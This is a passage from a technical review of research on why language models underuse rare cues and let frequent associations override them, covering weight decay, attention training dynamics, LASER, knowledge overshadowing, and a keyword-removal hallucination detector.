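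Most of this work concerns rare answers, but in the example with r, the cue is rare and B might be a common token elsewhere. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in a simplified transformer. Each fact combines a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and all answers are equally common. If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation.

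Under gradient descent, the model learned to use the relation before the subject. The ratio of the subject's learning time to the relation's grew roughly as √(S/R), where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subject took about twice as long. Until it learns to use the subject, such a model can predict that the answer to a question is a capital, but not reliably which one. An idealized version of Muon almost eliminated the delay. With an idealized version of Adam, the result depended on how the vectors represented the tokens, and the model could even learn to use the subject first.

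Rare cues can be misleading as well as useful, so learning everything at the same speed is not always better. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues in which a model could rely more on spurious features when it no longer learned simpler patterns first.

### Weight decay and the average loss

Most language models also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly toward zero at every step to keep training stable. Updates from frequent examples regularly offset this shrinkage, but weights that serve only a few examples receive few such updates.

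Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, tested the effect by training models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW. Besides the usual average loss, they calculated a token-balanced loss. This takes the average for each distinct token first and then averages over tokens, so a token that appears three times counts as much as "the". The two measures responded very differently to weight decay:

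| Weight decay | Average training loss | Token-balanced training loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the average loss by a third but more than doubled the token-balanced loss, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss most of the damage. The models also learned frequent tokens faster than rare ones, even though they were trained with a version of Adam, and stronger weight decay widened this difference in speed.

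The practical effect is probably smaller than the last row suggests. With weight decay at 0.1, a common setting, the token-balanced loss rose by only 6%. Even at 1.0, accuracy averaged the same way was 98.7%, compared with 98.8% without weight decay, so the models mostly became less confident rather than changing their answers. These figures also come from training text that the models had nearly memorized, whereas a model trained in a single pass over a huge corpus sees most of its text only once.

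Pinto and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on an idealized model of the last layer. In this model, training does not learn a token at all if its number of occurrences n satisfies

n ≤ λ₁ λ₂ N² (V − 1)/V,

where N is the number of training examples, V is the size of the vocabulary, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the decay on the output weights and on the internal representations. Doubling both strengths makes the threshold four times as high. Because the result describes the best possible solution, longer training would not help. In the example with r, by contrast, the model would eventually learn the rare case if training continued. Weight decay can turn such a delay into a permanent gap.

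*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) found a narrower effect in OLMoE, an open language model trained on about 5 trillion tokens with a weight decay of 0.1. The input vectors of 251 tokens had shrunk almost to zero. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that occurred even once had a vector of normal size. At this setting, weight decay seems to have erased only the vectors of tokens that never appeared in training, not those of rare tokens. However, a vector of normal size does not show that the model learned to use the token well.

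### Facts that a model has learned but does not use

These findings explain why a model may be slow to learn that r leads to B, or never learn it, but not why a model that has learned this would still answer A, as in the errors Simhi and colleagues found on questions whose answers the models had learned.

Slow learning probably did not cause the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to associations with the subject either, because these were most common for well-known subjects, which a model has had many chances to learn about. Explaining these errors requires looking at what happens when the model runs, including how its attention and feed-forward layers handle a frequent cue and a rare one in the same input.

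## How attention and feed-forward layers treat rare and frequent items

A model may have learned what a rare token means and still give it too little weight when it appears in a text. Whether this happens depends on the model's attention and feed-forward layers. Most of what researchers know about how training shapes these layers comes from models small enough to analyze mathematically.

### Attention in a one-layer model

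Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, analyzed a transformer with one attention layer and one decoder layer, which turns the output of attention into scores for the next token. The last token of the input is the query, and the tokens before it are the context. For example, if an input ends in "drank" and the next token is either "milk" or "wine", then "drank" is the query.

The analysis replaces the usual weight matrices with two tables. One holds an attention score z for each pair of query and context token, and the other holds the decoder's scores for each pair of context token and next token. All entries start at zero, and SGD adjusts them.

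Tian and colleagues make the problem solvable by assuming that the model ignores word order, the input is very long, and the decoder learns much faster than attention. They also assume that each next token always follows the same query, that all next tokens are equally frequent, and that the contexts of different next tokens overlap only slightly.

In a very long input, the share of the context that a token l makes up approaches its probability P(l | m, n), where m is the query and n is the next token. A token collects attention every time it occurs, so its total attention score, before softmax scales the scores to add up to one, is

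P(l | m, n) exp(z).

Before training, every z is zero, so a token that makes up 2% of the context gets 2% of the attention. Frequent tokens therefore start with an advantage.

What happens next depends on whether a token is common or distinct. A common token appears with several next tokens, as "the" does with both "milk" and "wine", while a distinct token appears with only one. For example, "kitten", "saucer" and "calf" would be distinct if they appeared only before "milk".

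### Which tokens gain attention and which lose it

During training, z rises for distinct tokens and falls for common ones. Tian and colleagues call this the discriminative bias. Attending to "the" gives the decoder the same evidence before "milk" as before "wine", which makes the two kinds of text harder to tell apart. The proof covers one common token, or several if the data are symmetric. Frequency alone therefore doesn't give a word a lasting advantage if the word appears everywhere.

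The second bias, the frequency bias, concerns distinct tokens that share a next token. For each of them, z rises at a rate proportional to the square of the token's current share of attention, so the token that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Let R be the ratio of the leading token's attention to that of another distinct token. If z is the leading token's score, then at time t

R(t)² − 1 = (R(0)² − 1) exp(2z(t)).

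Suppose "kitten" makes up 2% of the context, "saucer" 1% and "calf" 0.2%. At the start, "kitten" gets twice as much attention as "saucer" and 10 times as much as "calf". By the time z for "kitten" reaches 1, z has risen by only 0.12 for "saucer" and 0.004 for "calf", and the attention ratios have grown to 4.8 and 27. The rarest token loses its share of attention first, even though its z never falls and it predicts "milk" as reliably as "kitten" does.

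In this example the loss is harmless, since all three words support the same answer. The theory is less informative about atypical cases. In the previous section's example, the rare token r leads to B and the rest of the context usually leads to A. Attention should shift toward r, because r is a distinct token and the other tokens are common. But the theory assumes that all next tokens are equally frequent, and A was 99 times as frequent as B.

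The discriminative bias can also strengthen a spurious cue. If "Tuesday" happens to appear only before "milk" in a small dataset, it counts as distinct and gains attention. Tian and colleagues suggest that many such tokens would be suppressed in a larger dataset, where they would also appear before other words.

### Why attention stops narrowing

If attention kept shifting toward distinct tokens at full speed, "kitten" would end up with nearly all of it. The shift slows partly because attention learns from the decoder's errors, which shrink as the predictions improve. It also depends on how much the contexts of different next tokens overlap, and that overlap shrinks as common tokens lose attention.

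The slowdown sets in after roughly

t₀ = 2K ln(M) / η

training steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M is the size of the vocabulary and η is the decoder's learning rate. With 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, this is about 276 steps. Before that point, the factor exp(2z) for the leading token grows as a power of time. Afterward it grows only logarithmically. Attention never quite stops changing, but it changes so slowly that the mix of tokens looks fixed. The "scan" of the title is the gradual narrowing, and the "snap" is this apparent freeze. A faster decoder brings the freeze forward and leaves attention spread over more tokens. This part of the theory is an estimate for the case of one query and one common token, not a general proof.

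In a test on artificial data with two next tokens, SGD concentrated attention on the most frequent distinct tokens. With Adam, attention favored different distinct tokens depending on the learning rate. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variants, so these models may not show the frequency bias in this simple form.

Tian and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using SGD. Attention in the first layer concentrated on fewer tokens and then almost stopped changing, even though the learning rate was constant. The experiment supports the narrowing and the freeze, but it does not test whether rarer tokens lose attention first, because the order was not reported.

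### The usual answer and the answer in the text

The model in *Scan and Snap* has no standard feed-forward layer. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) added one in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* and studied a task where a fixed association competes with information in the input.

Each training text is a string of 256 characters that ends in a trigger, say "q". Each text has its own correct answer, drawn at random from 65 characters. Whenever "q" appears in the text, the next character is the correct answer half the time and a generic token the other half. The model has to predict what follows the final "q". The generic token is the same in every text, so a model can learn to associate it with "q", but the correct answer changes, so the model has to find it by looking at what followed "q" earlier in the text.

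A similar choice arises in ordinary language. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a natural continuation regardless of the earlier text, but "Mary" is natural only if the text has mentioned her.

A two-layer transformer learned to predict the generic token within a few training steps and the correct answer only later. By the end of training it gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. Removing the second layer's feed-forward step raised the probability of the correct answer to about 0.98. Attention in that layer had learned to pick out the places where the correct answer followed "q" and ignore those where the generic token did. The fixed association was thus stored mainly in the feed-forward step, while attention searched the text.

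Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to gradient noise, which is how much the gradient varies from one sample of texts to another. The feed-forward step works only on the last position, which always holds "q", so every text gives it a clean example of what follows the trigger. Attention starts by averaging over the whole text, where "q" is one character among many.

They proved this for the first training step of a simplified model with one layer. Let α be the share of cases in which the generic token follows the trigger, N the number of ordinary tokens and m the number of texts in the sample. The table shows how far the first step moves the score of the generic token above the other scores, per unit of learning rate:

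| Part of the model | Average movement | Texts needed for a reliable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | α | A small number, growing only with the logarithm of N |
| Attention layer | about α/N | A number that grows in proportion to N |

With 65 characters, the signal in the attention layer is 65 times weaker. The noise also shrinks as m grows, so attention could learn the association too, but only from many more texts.

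A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer accounts for the generic token, the remaining error pushes attention more strongly toward the correct answer than toward the generic token. This is consistent with an experiment in which a model first trained without the generic token attended to whatever followed "q". After further training with the generic token, its attention narrowed to the correct answers.

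When the model had no feed-forward layers, attention had to store both kinds of information. It stored the generic token in the weakest component of the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on. Removing this component barely affected the correct answer.

### Removing the weakest components of a layer

The work by Chen and colleagues built on a surprising result in larger models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, improved the accuracy of trained language models by deleting parts of their weight matrices. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), splits a matrix W into components:

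W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component detects one direction in the input (v) and writes to one direction in the output (u), with strength σ. LASER keeps the strongest components and deletes the rest, sometimes as many as 99%, without further training. The team used a fifth of each dataset to search for the best matrix and amount to delete, and measured accuracy on the remainder.

LASER's largest gains came from cuts to feed-forward matrices in later layers, while cuts to early ones did harm. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gain was greatest for facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together in the training data. Since LASER adds no information, the model must already have stored something about these facts that it failed to use.

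The original model had often answered with words such as "the" or "of" on the questions that LASER corrected. When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the weak components that LASER deletes, it produced either such generic words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that these components support conflicting answers, and that the conflict produces a generic word.

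Chen and colleagues give a simple example with Pythia-1B, a model from a family whose developers released many checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). They gave it the words "Madrid is located in" and recorded the probabilities of the next token:

| Next token | Full model | After LASER |
|---|---:|---:|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
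| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

"The" is not a wrong answer here. The full model went on to write "the north of Spain", which names the right country, though Madrid is in the center. Without LASER, it also predicted "Spain" when given the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". The example shows that a general association with "in" competes with a more specific one with Madrid, and that the two depend on partly separate components. It does not show that the model lacked the fact or could not express it.

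The deleted components are also useful, since removing them with LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary text from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. Accuracy gains were uneven. Meta's Llama 2 improved by only 2 points on the same factual questions, and GPT-J did not improve at all on a set of questions that required combining several facts.

LASER's effect on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. With one example, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1%. With the standard eight, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama's by 2.2 points. Eight examples may already steer the model away from generic continuations, in which case deleting weights would only reduce accuracy.

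### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Feed-forward layers serve more than frequent associations, although these experiments might suggest otherwise. Larger models also develop feed-forward neurons that strongly affect rare tokens. A neuron here is one entry in the expanded vector inside the feed-forward step.

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value, measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed, and ranked the neurons by the size of this change. Influence followed a power law over much of the upper part of the ranking, but a small group at the top, 1.7% of the neurons in Pythia-410M, had more influence than the power law predicts. This group was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

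Some of these neurons raise the probability of rare tokens and others lower it, so a large effect on rare tokens is not always helpful. *Emergent Specialization* builds on *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), which found neurons that shift a model's output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. The 2024 paper also found that when a model is less confident, its predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies and so favor common tokens.

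*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, repeated the analysis on common tokens and found no such group at the top of the ranking. It also looked for attention heads specific to rare tokens. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Disabling a single head had little effect on the rare-token neurons, but disabling all the heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45% to 50%. These neurons seem to receive their input through the same attention heads that process every other token.

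Liu and colleagues conclude that rare-token neurons are spread through the layer instead of forming separate modules, but their own evidence is mixed. In Pythia-1B, a measure of clustering was 0.39 for these neurons and 0.17 for random ones, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) used a different definition of rarity and found almost no difference in two models.

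Both of the team's papers study only the last feed-forward layer and only next-token prediction, so it is unknown whether the neurons help a model answer questions about rare subjects. The papers also define "rare" differently. *Emergent Specialization* counted the less frequent half of tokens as rare. *Distributed Specialization* used a stricter limit of 15% but excluded the rarest tokens because the results for them were unstable. A model may have no such neurons for tokens that appeared only a few times in its training data.

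### From small models to large ones

For their small model, Tian and colleagues assumed that the decoder learns faster than attention, and this assumption has since gained support. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained both layers together to decide whether a particular symbol appears anywhere in a string, and the output layer did learn first. They also proved that updating attention once and then training the output layer fails on this task, but that the same procedure succeeds if it starts with an update to the output layer. Until the output layer has begun to associate the symbol with the answer, its errors provide little information about which positions attention should weight. Their model has only one attention layer with a single head.

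In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier theory, including *Scan and Snap*, for leaving out features such as word order. Their analysis includes it, along with several layers and natural text. They show that early in training, the weights closely follow simple statistics of the text, such as which token comes next and which tokens appear earlier in the same passage. In children's stories, for instance, "fish" becomes linked to "pond" and "lake".

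One of these statistics shows directly why rare tokens start behind. For a token i and a possible next token j, the early output weight is proportional to

P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Both terms contain P(i), the frequency of the first token. If two tokens predict their successors equally well but one is 100 times rarer, its early associations are 100 times weaker. This is the imbalance in the gradient from the previous section, now visible in the weights.

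The formulas matched a three-layer model without feed-forward layers almost perfectly at first. With a higher learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 (where 1 is a perfect match) after 100 passes through the data. In Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers and many heads, the match was also strong early in training but weakened as the model learned more than simple associations, starting in the earlier layers.

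Pythia-1B learned to predict a common word before it learned to pick the right name from the context, the same order as in the noisy recall task. Chen and colleagues tested the model's checkpoints on 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the best continuation is "Mary". Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the". It preferred the right name to both "the" and the other name only after about 2,000 steps. At step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the", and LASER raised this ratio to 12.3.

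There is therefore fairly good evidence that a transformer learns general associations before it learns to use the specific context, and that these associations still compete with the context after training. The division between feed-forward layers and attention is less clear. Chen and colleagues count "Spain" as an answer that requires reasoning over the context, because it depends on "Madrid" as well as "in". But the link between Madrid and Spain is also a stored fact, and other research locates many such facts in feed-forward layers.

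The frequency bias in attention has the weakest support outside small models. None of these studies measured whether a large model trained with Adam drops the rarer of two useful cues first. Testing this would require inputs that contain both a frequent and a rare cue, with the answer depending on the rare one.

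## How a frequent association overrides a rare cue

When researchers asked a language model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. Text about North Korea mentions him often but seldom includes "singer", an otherwise common word, so the word had little effect on the answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such errors as overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses the effect of a rarer cue in the same input.

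The definition compares two sets of training statements that share most of their words. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". Both begin with "Happy", so the second word should decide the answer. If the training data contains many more "Happy New Year" statements, a model may ignore "Groundhog" and complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

### Measuring overshadowing

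Let A be the answer that goes with the frequent cue. Zhang and colleagues measure two rates:

RR = P(A | shared words, frequent cue)

HR = P(A | shared words, rare cue)

RR is the recall rate, or how often the model gives A when A is correct. HR is the hallucination rate, or how often it gives A when the rare cue calls for something else. Their ratio is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

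If a model gives A in 90% of the cases where A is correct and in 45% of the cases where A is wrong, R is 45/90, or 0.5. An R of 1 means that changing the cue makes no difference to how often the model gives A. We divide by the first rate because a model that has barely learned A will seldom give it in the wrong place either. R counts only the errors where the model wrongly gives A, so completing "Happy Groundhog" with "sandwich" is wrong but does not raise R.

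### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues studied how R depends on three quantities:

- Relative popularity (P) is the number of training statements with the frequent answer divided by the number with the rare one.
- Relative length (L) is the length of the shared words and the rare cue together, divided by the length of the cue alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the cue is one word out of seven, so L is 7.
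- Model size (S) is the number of parameters.

The team trained models on strings of random tokens because nobody can count every way ordinary text expresses a fact. In a set with a popularity ratio (P) of 5:1, five strings with different cues led to one answer, and a sixth string led to another. The team tested ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, with 100 sets for each. Relative length (L) ranged from 1 to 100, and the models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. The team varied one quantity at a time and held the others constant, usually with P and L at 5.

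In each case, R rose in a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript zero are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because the formulas grow without bound but HR cannot exceed 100%. It also doesn't give the rate when several quantities change at once.

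A model that ignores the rare cue and always picks the most likely answer has an R of 1 whether the ratio is 2:1 or 100:1. If R rises with the ratio, the models must have learned to use the cue in some sets, and in fewer sets when the imbalance was greater. This fits the earlier finding that rarer patterns produce a weaker training signal.

To test the law on ordinary language, the team fine-tuned models (trained them further) on seven tasks, including questions about times, places, negation and arithmetic. The lines fitted to the random strings predicted the rates on these tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, or about four percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

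The check is narrower than the list of tasks suggests, because the team invented many of the facts so that models could not already know them. In the task about places, five events all had the answer "Dubai", while a sixth, a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London, had the answer "Istanbul". Nothing in the description suggests Istanbul, so a model that answers "Dubai" has failed to memorize an arbitrary exception rather than overlooked a word that a careful reader would use.

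Evidence from models trained on real text consists mostly of examples. Researchers asked an OLMo model questions and counted relevant mentions in its public training data. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, the model listed Barack and Michelle Obama. The data contained 15,446 relevant mentions of heterosexual marriages and 4,045 of homosexual ones. These counts fit the theory that a frequent association overrides a rare cue, but a few selected questions cannot show how common such errors are.

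OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When the prompt described the box at greater length, GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment about a living cat. The longer prompt also mentioned something radioactive, which brought it closer to the original story, so the change may reflect a stronger association as well as the longer text.

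Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, deriving an upper bound on a model's error on the popular statements. This bound falls as popularity and length increase. They argue that a pattern that generalizes better will also spread to cases where it does not apply. The bound covers only the popular statements, so it does not prove that errors on the rare ones must rise, and it does not explain the effect of model size.

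### Whether larger models do worse

An earlier paper from the same team, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), had already reported more overshadowing in the larger of five fine-tuned models, which ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The paper compared this to results on Memo Trap, a test that asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, where larger models were more likely to give the usual one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare patterns into frequent ones.

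This part of the law is the least certain. Even the largest model tested was small by current standards, and the comparison mixed model families that differ in more than size. The team also fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters in batches of 16 examples, but used single examples for those with 6 or 7 billion. Batch size can affect how well a model learns rare items, as explained earlier.

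The result may also depend on when the researcher measures it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random strings and measured R after each pass through the data. R often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models reached the peak sooner but recovered faster, so they would look worse than smaller models in an early test but could look better in a later one.

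Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall much as in the earlier example of the rare token r. Training mainly fits the popular strings until the rare ones make up a large share of the remaining loss, and then it mainly fits the rare ones.

They also found that as overshadowing declined, some attention heads began to put more than a fifth of their attention on the distinguishing token, one of five tokens in the prompt. These heads tended to disappear when overshadowing grew. In a few examples, removing connections that did little to separate the two cues restored the right answer.

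A large model trained on real text may not recover as fully as the models in this experiment. These models saw the same strings many times and were tested on strings from the training data, so an R of zero means they had memorized the exceptions. Recovery took longer when the dataset was larger and more varied. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why overshadowing persists in large pretrained models.

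*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) tested recall of real facts and found that larger models mainly improved on popular ones. They barely improved on rare facts, but they didn't get worse.

### Weighing prior strength against evidence

The log-linear law predicts how often overshadowing occurs, but not which answer wins in a particular prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a model of that choice. In their account, a prompt activates several "keys", which are learned patterns that each lead toward an answer. The final probability of an answer is an average over the keys, weighted by how strongly the prompt activates each one:

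P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(key | prompt) P(answer | prompt, key)

The keys are latent, meaning nobody observes them directly. The full version also separates each key from the relation it retrieves, such as winning a prize.

Suppose that only two keys matter, a right one (r) and a wrong one (w), and that each almost always produces its own answer. The odds between the answers are then the odds between the keys. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a key given the prompt is P(key) P(prompt | key) / P(prompt). The last term is the same for both keys and cancels out, which leaves

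P(right | prompt) / P(wrong | prompt) ≈ [P(r) / P(w)] × [P(prompt | r) / P(prompt | w)].

The first ratio compares the keys' prior strengths, or how common each key was in training. The second compares how well the prompt fits each key. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) derived this form in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. The main theorem of Hu and colleagues is simpler because it assumes that the prompt favors neither key, so the prior strengths largely decide the outcome.

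Suppose the wrong key is 50 times as common as the right one, but the prompt fits the right key 10 times as well. The odds of the right answer are then 1/50 × 10 = 1/5, a probability of about 17%. The prompt is evidence for the right answer, but it would have to fit the right key more than 50 times as well to make that answer the more likely one.

The usual answer can be a sensible guess when the input leaves the question open, as an earlier section explained. It is an error when the prompt rules that answer out, no matter how strong the prior. Tong and colleagues assume that the fit between prompt and key follows co-occurrence in the training data, and co-occurrence is a poor guide to exclusions. For example, the phrase "never received the Nobel Prize in Physics" excludes Albert Einstein, but its words appear near his name very often, so a model that relied on co-occurrence could treat the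 phrase as evidence for him.

### Choosing between similar scientists

Hu and colleagues built ScientistQA to test for such errors. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and kept the most similar 0.01% of all possible pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that broadly fitted both scientists in each pair and added one fact that ruled one of them out. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

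Each question came with two separate checks of the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. The team also ran a version that supplied both scientists' profiles. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers with web search and other tools turned off.

| Model and setting | Names only | Names only, both checks correct | Profiles supplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
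| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 19.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2 | 34.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 7.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3 | 6.2 | 0 |

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors occurred on questions where the model had passed both checks. The checks probably overstate the models' knowledge, since each is a yes-or-no question and guessing would pass both a quarter of the time. Even so, missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain results such as DeepSeek's 34.5%. The near-perfect scores with profiles show that the models could compare two scientists when given the facts. Their difficulty was retrieving the deciding fact when the rest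 of the description did not settle the answer.

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but it didn't help Gemini. Gemini's low error rates should be read with some caution because it helped write the questions.

Every model did better on questions where the wrong option was the more famous scientist, the opposite of what would be expected if the models simply preferred fame. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and the wrong option was the more famous one in 61% of questions. Claude with low thinking, for example, got 17.4% of those questions wrong, compared with 34.2% of the rest.

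The prior strength of a key therefore cannot depend only on how often a name appears. Hu and colleagues suggest that what matters is the link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university. They could not measure these links in the training data because the companies do not publish it, so their results are consistent with the latent-key model but do not confirm it.

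### Removing keywords and changing their frequency

Tong and colleagues tested the account more directly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used ScientistQA questions for which the model had passed both checks and looked for keywords naming an award, a place of education, a field, an occupation or a position. The sample contained 454 wrong answers and 612 correct ones.

To measure a keyword's influence, they first calculated the gap between the two names' average log-probability per token. They then neutralized the keyword by replacing its input vectors with the average vector for the whole vocabulary, and measured how much the gap changed. As a control, they did the same to unrelated words of equal length elsewhere in the question.

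In a separate test, the model wrote short descriptions of both scientists. The team counted how often each keyword appeared in descriptions of the scientist whose profile it came from, and how often it appeared in descriptions of the other scientist.

| Measure | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average effect of neutralizing a keyword | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Average effect of neutralizing control words | 0.037 | 0.000 |
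| Keyword appears in descriptions of its owner | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Keyword appears in descriptions of the other scientist | 7.8% | 6.5% |

A few words could change the model's preference considerably, but most control words had little effect. Places of education had the largest effect and occupations the smallest. For wrong answers, the effect of occupations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The model also linked keywords much more closely to one scientist than to the other. Part of that gap reflects ordinary knowledge, since the team had looked for attributes that distinguished the two profiles.

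These tests show that associations influence the answer, but not that their frequency in training is responsible. To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Two institutions served as the cues. One person in each pair had a strong link to the first institution and a weak link to the second, and the other person had the reverse. The weak link appeared in 2 of the 40 sentences, while the strong link appeared in 2 to 28, depending on the experimental condition.

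The team then trained the last four layers of three small models on these sentences. The test prompts included a biography of each person, and both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the correct answer depended only on the other facts. The table shows how much the model's preference changed, in log-probability per token, when the team switched from one institution to the other. The slope is the estimated change between the lowest and highest dose.

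| Model (3 billion parameters) | 2 of 40 sentences | 15 of 40 | 28 of 40 | Slope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

Every model more strongly favored the person whom training had linked more often to the institution. The slope was positive in all nine runs, which used three random seeds for each model. Because only the frequencies changed, this is good evidence that frequency caused the shift. However, the size of the shift varied about tenfold between models, and the results describe preferences, not how many answers became wrong. The experiment also added new facts to models that were already trained, and models may learn facts differently during their original training.

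### Strong associations behind correct answers

Neutralizing a keyword affected correct answers about as much as wrong ones, and the links between keywords and people were about equally strong. The odds formula predicts this. If the wrong key has a 50:1 advantage and the evidence for the right one is worth 100:1, the odds favor the right answer 2:1, even though the misleading association is as strong as in the earlier example. In other questions, the strong association favors the right answer.

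Wrong answers differ from correct ones in the direction of the keywords' effects and in how those effects add up. Tong and colleagues found that two keywords in the same question had strong effects in opposite directions in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers, compared with 13.7% for correct ones. The difference is modest, but it remained when they changed the threshold for a strong effect.

Another test used 91 questions that the model had answered wrongly, in which one keyword clearly supported the right answer and another supported the wrong one. The model answered each question ten more times. With the questions unchanged, it named the right scientist 37.9% of the time. Neutralizing the misleading keyword raised this to 52.4%, while neutralizing the helpful one lowered it to 15.4%. Neutralizing both lowered it to 25.9%. A method that removes every influential word would therefore discard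 useful evidence along with the misleading cue.

### Detecting errors by removing keywords

Removing the most influential keyword tends to affect wrong and correct answers differently. In one question, the model chose Peter Higgs when the answer was Stephen Hawking. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" made the model prefer Hawking, because the remaining evidence favored him. In another, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka, and removing the mention of a Canada Gairdner award left the two candidates almost tied.

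Tong and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. It neutralizes each short span of the prompt in turn, deletes the span with the largest effect, and repeats this on what remains. A classifier then uses the pattern of changes and information about the model's internal states to estimate whether the original answer was wrong.

They report its performance as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best of several detectors that use only internal states and the best of several that measure uncertainty, mostly from disagreement between repeated answers.

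| Questions | Keyword removal | Internal states | Uncertainty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ScientistQA, both checks correct | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.593 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.949 | 0.873 | 0.747 |
| DROP (reading and calculation) | 0.919 | 0.869 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.790 |

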